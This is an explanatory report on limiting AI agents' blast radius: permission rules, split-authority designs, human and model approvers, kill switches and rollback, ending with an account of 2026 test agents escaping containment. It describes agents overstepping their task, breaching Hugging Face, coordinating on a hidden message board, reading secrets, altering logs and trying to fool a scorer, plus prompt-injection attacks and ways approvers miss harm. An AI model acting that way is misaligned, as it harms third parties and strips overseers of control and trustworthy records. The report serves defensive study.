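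The pressure to add exceptions is strong. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether. A user who skips prompts may still have a working sandbox, but someone tired of approving commands will probably make exceptions for blocked domains too.

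OpenAI advises companies to write a narrow rule for a specific command instead of widening the agent's access, and a company's administrators can set limits that users can't override. Companies can use rules on individual actions with or without a sandbox. But if enforced limits stop the approved agent from installing a package a developer needs, the developer can run another agent on a personal laptop, with all the keys and no sandbox. A company that enforces strict limits therefore has to answer requests for exceptions quickly.

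## Can an agent's power be divided so that no single part can do serious harm?

A sandbox can keep the shop's support agent out of the payroll system, but it can't block undeserved refunds without also blocking deserved ones, because both use the same permitted call to the payment system. If a single model reads the email, decides that a refund is due and sends the money, anyone who misleads that model can make it send money. Long before computers, accountants handled this problem by having one person request a payment and another approve it. Researchers have divided agents' authority in similar ways. These divisions stop many attacks, but some leave the agent unable to do its job.

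### Permissions for a task nobody has seen yet

Dividing authority would matter less if a company could give an agent exactly the permissions each task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues show why this is hard, using an agent that operates a web browser. A developer tells the agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the developer's account. Nobody could have listed those permissions in advance, because they depend on the developer's request.

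The developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs write access. Some program has to work out the new permissions, but the agent's input now contains other people's comments, which could influence the result. Clearing the input first avoids this risk, but the agent loses what it has learned.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines overstepping as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires, and acknowledges that this set is often unknown in advance. Splitting authority between models makes it less important to identify the set perfectly, because the agent as a whole can hold broad powers as long as no single model can use them alone if someone misleads it.

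### One model reads and another acts

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One holds the tools and never sees text from strangers, while the other reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary code passes material between them. In the shop, an email about a broken kettle would go through these steps:

1. The code stores the email and tells the acting model only that an email has arrived.
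2. The acting model asks for the order number in it.
3. The reading model finds the number, and the code saves it under a label such as ORDER-1.
4. The acting model requests a lookup of ORDER-1, and the code fills in the real number.

The acting model receives none of the customer's text, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach it. But without that text it can't choose the next step, because that depends on whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or the opening hours.

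*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which the reading model passes nothing on. The researchers added hostile instructions to the fault reports in 232 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults for agents to repair. The divided agent followed none of the hostile instructions, but it also repaired none of the faults, because the model that could change the code had never read the reports.

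CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, recovers some usefulness by planning first. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the order mentioned in an email. A trusted model uses only that request to write a short program that extracts the order number, looks up the order and refunds it. A model without tools then reads the email and supplies the number. The email can't add a step because the program was finished before any model read the email.

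Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, chat, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only half as many tasks as an undefended agent, partly because the test gave its planner three attempts instead of the usual ten. CaMeL's creators reported that it completed about 35% of tasks, compared with 30.9% in this test. Planning everything in advance suits a refund better than a software repair, where each step depends on the result of the last.

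A fixed plan also doesn't protect the values that go into it. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked it to give front-door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but someone had tampered with the message, so a stranger got access. A rule against taking IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's legitimate request.

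Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, lets a little text through. An Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and a Safe Agent acts but can't read untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's actions so far and sends it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. For the kettle, the hint might be "Order 4417, kettle broken on arrival, wants refund". A separate check blocks hints that look like attacks. The design relies on the best current models being hard to hijack in so few words.

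| Test | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repair | Strict separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repair | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run on software repair. In AgentDojo, completion of tasks set in the messaging service Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a drop that the benchmark's average does not show.

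The attacks in the table were fixed in advance. Hu and colleagues also wrote an attack based on knowledge of how Twin Agent works, which could make the Explore Agent forward hostile hints. These hints got past the check in 57 of the 232 repair tasks, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all tasks) the Safe Agent did what the attacker wanted. The attack never succeeded again when the researchers reran the 11 tasks five times each. Its success therefore depended largely on luck, but an attacker who sends many malicious fault reports could still succeed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no formal guarantee.

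A narrower channel gives a firmer limit. In L3M, Amazon's agent harness, Eisenach and colleagues describe a reader that may answer a question only with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, while a 100-character hint in plain English characters can carry up to about 660 bits. If the shop asked, "Does this customer report a damaged item?", a hidden instruction could do no more than change the answer. A customer could get the same result by lying about the kettle, so the shop would still need its refund limit.

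The same reasoning works in the other direction, to keep secrets in. Suppose one agent can read private source code but has no internet connection, and it sends questions to a second agent that searches the web. If every question has a fixed length of k bytes and the agents have no other way to communicate, then:

information leaked ≤ 8k bits

This holds no matter how much the second agent sends out. But a single 100-byte question can contain a password, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total.

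### Planner, policy gate, executor and auditor

Keeping hostile text away from the acting model does nothing about a model that makes a mistake by itself. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instead divides the path from a proposed action to its effect among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate applies fixed rules to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person.
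- The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- The auditor regularly reviews the record of what happened.

If the shop used this design, the planner might propose a $40 refund on order 4417. The gate's approval would cover only that refund, so the executor would reject a request for $400. Jing's own system controls commands and files on a Windows computer. Each approval contains a digital fingerprint of the exact bytes that will run, and the fingerprint no longer matches if anyone changes a single byte. Each approval also works only once. Jing added both protections after earlier versions failed in testing.

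The test set has 313 cases. In 54 the agent does legitimate work, and in 74 it attempts something openly dangerous. Another 122 involve a forbidden action disguised to get past the rules, 31 involve tampering with an action after approval or misusing the approval, and 32 test whether the system refuses to act when part of it is broken. Jing ran eight versions of the system, adding protections step by step. The table covers five of those versions and includes only 117 of the disguised actions, because the other five could never have run.

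| Version | Disguised actions that got through, of 117 | Legitimate tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with a last check of the exact file | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The last check of the file made no difference to disguised actions, but with it the system blocked 90.3% of tampering cases, up from 61.3%. The final drop, from 36 cases to nine, came entirely from the sandbox. Dividing the roles therefore works best when combined with isolation.

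The 7.7% is a share of test cases, not the chance that an attempt succeeds. The gate applies fixed rules, so the same attempt should get the same result every time. An attacker who knows one of the nine gaps can use it repeatedly, but repeating a blocked attempt doesn't help. The percentage also depends on which cases Jing wrote. Adding 117 variations on attempts that the system already blocks would halve it without closing any gaps.

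The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two figures agree largely by coincidence, because the simulation had predicted none of the five. Three of the five deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and leftover files from the agent spoiled a fourth result. The fifth deleted a decoy file that the sandbox failed to protect because its limit on deletions didn't cover every disk.

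The refusals of legitimate tasks (six, or 11.1%) may be easier to fix. The gate approved all six, but the sandbox refused them because its list of permitted folders differed from the gate's. The sample is small, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

All these figures assume that nobody is watching, because Jing counted an action as carried out whenever the gate asked for a person's approval. Jing scored three language models the same way after telling them to seek approval before anything dangerous, and reports that they permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. That overstates how often they would have acted without asking, because a model that properly stopped to ask still counted as failing. The models' inconsistency is better evidence against using one as the gate. With randomness set to its minimum, five repeats of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of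 the time, depending on the model.

When eight programs wrote to the auditor's log at once, 31% of the records disappeared until Jing added a lock that made the programs take turns. Jing found this fault and three others by running the system, after a design review had missed all four. One person designed, built and tested all of this on a single computer, so an independent test would be useful.

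### When one agent can ask another

A clerk can't approve their own expense claim, but agents can get around a similar separation of duties by passing requests to each other, according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. Suppose the shop installs a parcel-tracking agent from an outside supplier. It can't issue refunds, but it can send messages to the support agent, which can. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with a search agent that had no access to a smart lock but got the trusted lock agent to open the door.

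Their defence, SEAgent, applies mandatory access rules, which the agents can't change. It labels each agent as trusted or unverified and each tool by how sensitive it is. As the agents work, it maps which agents have passed information to which others. One rule blocks any use of a sensitive tool if the path to it started at an unverified agent, however many trusted agents lie in between. In the shop, this rule would block a refund that started with the parcel tracker.

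No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, whereas 39% succeeded against an undefended agent on AgentDojo. But these tests mostly cover single agents. For chains of agents, Ji and colleagues give only a worked example, because they knew of no large benchmark for them. They switched the rules off when they measured usefulness with several agents.

SEAgent would also be difficult to use in the shop. Another of its standard rules blocks sensitive changes that follow from unfiltered outside information, which includes customers' emails, so it would block every refund. The shop could change the rule to ask a person instead, or label emails as trusted and lose the protection. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when attacked, but as far as anyone knows,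 the PocketOS agent overstepped without an attack.

L3M limits what each agent can receive. An agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates, but never to itself, and a request for more than the creator holds fails outright. The creator also lends each new agent part of its allowance of model calls. Microsoft's toolkit has a similar rule for delegation, but Eisenach and colleagues proved theirs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover the individual checks in the code, not the system as a whole. A hijacked agent can still do anything its permissions allow.

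They also measured how much such limits reduce performance, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. With three attempts at each task, L3M solved 41.7% when the agent could run any command without review. It solved 27.0%, about a third fewer, when the agent could take only actions that the harness could undo or whose reach a person had limited beforehand. Claude Code, using the same model with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. L3M was well behind even without the restriction, so some of the gap reflects its new, untuned harness.

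### A person as the second holder

A human reviewer may know things the rules don't cover, such as that a kettle was recalled by its maker last week. Human approval also lets a company keep strict rules and still allow occasional exceptions. In Jing's design, an action that needs approval doesn't run if nobody answers, so an absent reviewer causes delay but no damage. An inattentive reviewer is a bigger problem because they might approve a harmful action.

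*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Code review can miss actions such as deleting a database or sending out a password, which may leave no trace in the finished code. The share of developers who often approved without looking closely was highest for connecting to the internet or outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

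Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to check requests less. But those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. The survey relies on developers' own accounts, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general.

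Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they came to click through familiar prompts out of habit, and sometimes skipped checks when they were short of time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect in 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of AI-written code during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by about a fifth between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and if the agents improved, it was reasonable to approve more and comment less.

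Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. A prompt typically shows the command but not which files it will change, and a short command can start a long script that the user never sees. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

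Even careful users would approve nearly every request, because most are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence of carelessness, because few of them refused a planted request that was plainly dangerous. Users also seem to pay more attention when the question is worth answering. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users who reject a plan have evidently read it, though they may dislike it rather than think it dangerous.

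### A second model as the approver

The most widely used of these divisions in products is a second model that approves the first one's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the approving model sees only the user's messages and the proposed actions, not the web pages and files that the agent reads. Anthropic says this keeps most hostile text away from the approver and prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision. This is a variant of Willison's division in which the model that reads strangers' text can still act, but needs approval for most risky actions from a model that hasn't read that text. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

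Anthropic tested the approver on 52 real actions in which its agents had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The approver blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, far fewer than Jing's 11.1%, though the two tests used very different tasks.

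Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the approver, because only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off. The results for Codex are more informative. Attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a mode similar to Claude's auto mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

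L3M also has a reviewing model that has no tools, and the two models discuss each risky tool call for up to two rounds. Only 2.4% of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. The discussions increased the agent's model calls by about 85% and had no clear effect on how many tasks it solved.

By late 2026, customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can use a second model as an approver. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Microsoft's toolkit provides a policy gate. CaMeL, Twin Agent, SEAgent and Jing's four roles are research designs, and the published evidence for them comes from benchmarks and demonstrations. Amazon's researchers have released L3M as open-source software, but describe it as a first implementation.

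In Anthropic's experiment, adding a human reviewer to the second model would have stopped few additional dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers caught only six of those it missed, so requiring both to approve every action would have raised the total to just 943. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They are more likely to do that well if they see a few such changes a week, with the effects explained, than if they have already clicked "approve" 50 times that morning.

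## How quickly can a misbehaving agent be stopped and its actions undone?

Permissions, sandboxes and approvals limit what an agent can reach and do, but its blast radius also depends on speed and reversibility. Someone has to notice a problem before they can stop the agent, and noticing it can take far longer than stopping the agent. One of the laboratory incidents of 2026 went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

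### Rate limits

TechRadar reported an alleged incident in which an agent deleted some 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A person who took 30 minutes to respond would have arrived about 28 minutes after the deletion finished.

A rate limit slows the agent down so that people have time to act. A sample policy that mosiddi gives for Microsoft's toolkit allows 100 calls a minute, which is at most 3,000 in half an hour. As an illustration, if each call deleted one file, the agent would have destroyed 3,000 files by the time somebody stopped it, and would have needed eight hours to delete them all. In general:

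damage ≤ calls per minute × damage per call × minutes until the stop

A rate limit doesn't limit the damage a single call can do. The first call can be enough to delete a whole database, as happened at PocketOS.

A company can also limit how much data each call returns. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Blast Radius* (2026) suggests 30 calls a minute and 500 rows per query as example settings. Even with both limits, an agent could read 15,000 records a minute and copy all 200,000 of the online shop's customer records in under 14 minutes. The shop's support agent handles about 40 emails an hour, so a cap of 100 records an hour would protect far more data without slowing it down. Such a cap is harder to set for a coding agent, which may legitimately need to open thousands of files in a few minutes.

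### Automatic cut-offs

A circuit breaker is an automatic cut-off that stops an agent as soon as some count passes a threshold. For example, a file server could block any program that deletes more than 50 files in a minute. If an agent were deleting 466 files a second, the server would block it after about a tenth of a second, and nearly all of the 48,000 files would survive. The server has to count files rather than the agent's calls, because a single call could delete them all. The limit would also block a legitimate clear-out of old files until somebody made an exception.

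Many cut-offs count errors or policy violations instead, as Microsoft's 1% threshold does. These miss harmful actions that succeed because, as Obsidian Security points out, an unintended action that works leaves no failed operation to catch.

Counting errors is more useful when an agent keeps trying to fix a problem. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. With a limit of, say, three repair attempts, a person would take over before the agent had done much more damage.

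A cut-off can cause problems by interrupting an agent halfway through a job. If it stops the shop's agent between sending a refund and recording it, whoever takes over may pay the customer twice.

### Revoking credentials

Cancelling an agent's credential should shut the agent out of every system that accepts it, wherever the agent is running. The cutoff is often delayed, because many services issue access tokens, temporary passes that keep working until they expire. Microsoft says tokens from Entra ID, its sign-in system, last an hour by default. An agent capped at 100 calls a minute could make up to 6,000 more calls in that hour.

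Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets a service reject a token soon after an administrator disables the account. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, announced it for Azure DevOps, a service for software developers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 post about extending it to the identities that software uses to sign in, which matter more for agents. Programs that don't support the feature keep the ordinary one-hour token, as Graslie explains in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*. A company therefore has to check whether each program its agents use supports it.

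Revocation is harder still if the agent has no identity of its own. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 leaders that the research platform Gather ran for NewCore in November. At most of their companies, agents can sign in with the credentials of the person they work for. Most of the companies also use three or more sign-in methods. Cancelling an employee's password would then lock out the employee and might still leave the agent another way in.

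### Stopping the process

A kill switch ends the program that runs the agent. It can work within seconds, but the activity may continue for several reasons:

- The agent's tokens are still valid, and another program or an attacker may hold a copy.
- The agent has scheduled a job, such as a nightly script, that runs without it.
- It has started copies or helpers, which run as separate programs.
- Other agents are already acting on its instructions.
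- The server automatically restarts any program that stops.

Suppose the shop's support agent has misread a policy and told a second agent to refund every kettle sold in March. Killing the support agent would not stop the refunds. The shop would need a record of which agents the support agent had messaged and what it had created. The shop could also tie each helper's credential to its creator's, so that cancelling the creator's credential also cancelled the helper's.

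### Revoke, disconnect, then investigate

Obsidian Security recommends revoking the agent's identity first, then cutting its access to tools, and only then investigating, because an agent keeps acting while people investigate. At the shop, staff would cancel the agent's tokens in every connected system and replace any key it shared with other programs. They would then suspend the agent and disconnect its tools before tracing what it had done and which other agents had received its data.

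Stopping an agent in a hurry can destroy evidence. The text the model was working from may exist only in the program's memory, and deleting a container deletes the files inside it. Quarantine avoids this by pausing the agent's container or virtual machine with its network connections closed, so investigators can examine it later. This works only if something enforces the quarantine, and the reference version of Microsoft's toolkit does not. Keeping logs outside the agent's reach also lets staff stop the agent quickly without losing them.

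Revoking an agent's access also stops its useful work. The shop's staff would have to answer 40 emails an hour by hand, and an employee who isn't sure they have the authority to cause that may hesitate to revoke it. *The AI Security Gap*, published by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors and security staff, therefore lists decision authority and fallback options among the things an organisation needs before an incident.

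### How many organisations can do this, and how to test it

In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. The 56% doesn't mean that more than half of organisations would be slow, because some auditors and privacy specialists may not know what their engineers can do. The poll also asked about AI systems in general, not agents specifically.

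Other surveys asked about agents specifically, but their sponsors have something to sell. In NewCore's survey, two-thirds of leaders could not cut off an agent in one step. Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have this ability, although Zorz notes that the survey doesn't show which came first. The security company Salt Security gathered more than 380 responses, and 17.5% said their organisations could interrupt misbehaving agents automatically, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 225 security leaders and found that 60% lacked the basic controls to stop a misbehaving agent quickly, according to Wondrasek's *The 35% Problem* (2026).

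These results are compatible, because stopping an agent automatically, quickly and in one move are different abilities. A company that needs four steps might still finish in five minutes. News coverage can blur such differences. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. Asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% picked kill-switch procedures and 38% picked reporting AI failures to regulators. Those answers add up to 72%, but a bank can be poorly prepared and still have a kill switch.

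A company could run a drill to measure how quickly it can stop an agent. It could let a harmless agent send steady requests to a test database, then ask the staff on duty, without warning, to stop it. The company should measure the time until any service last accepts a request from the agent, which may be long after a dashboard shows the agent as stopped. Somebody should keep watching for at least an hour in case old tokens still work, and overnight in case a scheduled job starts. Microsoft's toolkit also includes nine templates for deliberately causing faults, such as tool timeouts and corrupted memory.

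### Compensating actions

One method for undoing a stopped agent's actions dates from 1987, when Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long job divided into steps, each with a matching action that reverses it. If a step fails, the program reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes recent agent systems that borrow the idea, including one with an "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions.

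In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built software that logs every tool call, so undoing an agent's actions does not depend on the agent remembering them. When a call fails, the software tries again, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses the earlier calls. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation number from the log.

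In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With RAC, it succeeded in two of three. When the test was repeated with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a clean reversal.

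If RAC can't find a reversing action for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing, so the clean-up would skip a leaked file. In mosiddi's example of a saga, an agent drafts an email, sends it and updates a customer database, and the toolkit runs compensating actions if the last step fails. But nobody can unsend the email, so the best compensation is a second email correcting the first.

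Reversal also starts only when the system detects a failure, so an undeserved refund that goes through would not trigger it. By the time staff notice, they may have revoked the agent's credentials, so the recovery program needs its own. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) rates rollback as the most demanding of six ways to interrupt an agent, because it requires both saved checkpoints and a reversing action for each tool.

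### Backups the agent cannot touch

An organisation can restore a backup without a list of everything the agent did, but only if the agent couldn't use its credentials to reach the backup. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company's off-site copies were out of the agent's reach.

Restoring a saved copy to undo an agent's change can also erase good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on small text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the copy erased the later edit in all eight cases. A program that compared the versions could remove the agent's change and keep the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

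Backups also fail against slow damage. If an agent introduced small errors into the shop's prices for 60 days and the shop kept each backup for only 30 days, every backup would contain errors.

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) surveyed 804 decision-makers at large companies that use agents. Rubrik, which sells software for undoing agents' mistakes, supported the survey. It found that 30% had robust, fully tested rollback, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident. Keepit, a backup company, surveyed over 300 IT decision-makers. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of them were confident their recovery plans covered agents, while 32% tested the plans monthly. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, and some of the others may test every quarter.

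### Which actions need approval beforehand

If a company can't reliably stop or reverse an action, it has to decide whether to allow it before it runs. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are and give each class a default rule. The table applies their classes to invented examples from the shop.

| Class | Example | How the shop would undo it | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
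| No effect | Looking up an order | Nothing to undo | Act |
| Restorable | Saving a draft reply | Delete the draft | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Charging a customer for a replacement kettle | Return the money, for a known fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Deleting a record that only an administrator can restore | Ask the administrator to restore the backup | Ask each time |
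| Irreversible | Publishing a password or a customer's address | Impossible | Never act alone |

A protected backup doesn't make it safe to let an agent delete records without asking first. The barrier that keeps the agent from damaging the backup may also keep it from restoring the records, so a person has to spend time on each mistaken deletion. Published secrets also differ in how much harm they do, because a shop can make a leaked password useless by changing it but can't do the same for a customer's home address.

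Sorting actions this way takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the rest were stricter.

Asking for approval of everything beyond the first two classes would also produce many prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi applied this policy to recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, 651 of 770 successful runs (85%) would have stopped for approval at least once. The studies of human reviewers found that people who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them.

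Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace an assessment of how serious the harm would be. The shop could let routine replies go out without approval but require it for any single action that could do serious damage that stopping the agent or restoring a backup would not repair, such as exporting the customer table. mosiddi's sample policy requires two approvals for deletions and changes to production data. In NewCore's survey, half of the leaders named at least one action that their agents could take without approval but that they thought should need it.

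## What happened when AI laboratories' test environments failed to contain their models in 2026?

AI laboratories' hacking tests provide the fullest public record of how well isolation works against capable agents. In a typical test, called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a computer the testers have set up and retrieve a secret, the flag. The testers switch off some of the safeguards that customers get, such as filters that block hacking requests, to find out the most the model can do. This leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone else.

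In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that test environments had failed to contain their AI models. The tests put more strain on containment than agents would in most companies, because the agents had been told to attack a target and some kept trying for more than a day.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a hacking test called ExploitGym, agents from OpenAI broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August.

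Each test run had its own container, with no direct internet connection and no intended way to contact other runs. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal server that fetches software packages from the internet. The runs shared this server, and many used the same credential. The server therefore indirectly connected the agents to the internet and to one another.

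Agents left each other messages on the server using only the shared credential, which linked runs that were supposed to be separate. The isolation between runs therefore had a gap from the start. Agents got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in the server, including some that nobody had known about.

OpenAI had several warnings before July. Agents first got online through the server on 26 May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights these two episodes. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, and investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

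OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new runs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Removing the credential hadn't separated the runs, because they still shared the server.

Agents next found Hugging Face users' credentials that were publicly exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's summary of its analysis. That averages about five a minute, far below the limit of 100 calls a minute in the sample policy for Microsoft's toolkit, so such a limit might never have triggered.

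Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, about eight days after its agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July.

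Stopping the agents also took time. The alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, agents regained administrator access to the package server using material left behind by earlier agents. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

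Some barriers held. Modal, a cloud company, was hosting a hacking test for one of its customers, and the agents took over that customer's container. They didn't reach Modal's platform or other customers' containers from there, and Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". But the container had an internet connection, so the agents used it to launch attacks elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. There, they also proposed a change to a private code repository, but it was closed without reaching any released software.

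### The independent investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

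Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' effort was aimed at fooling an automated scorer, rather than at stealing answers as early reports had said. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to evade this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

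The investigators and OpenAI disagree about whether the records of the agents' actions are reliable. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, though all the alterations were small trials. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the finding is still another reason to keep logs where agents cannot access them.

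The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it covers little else. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions, which didn't cover the safeguards, the training or OpenAI's planned repairs. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers state that they disclosed any important removals. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage laboratories from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

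### Unsolvable tasks and missing safeguards

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

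(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

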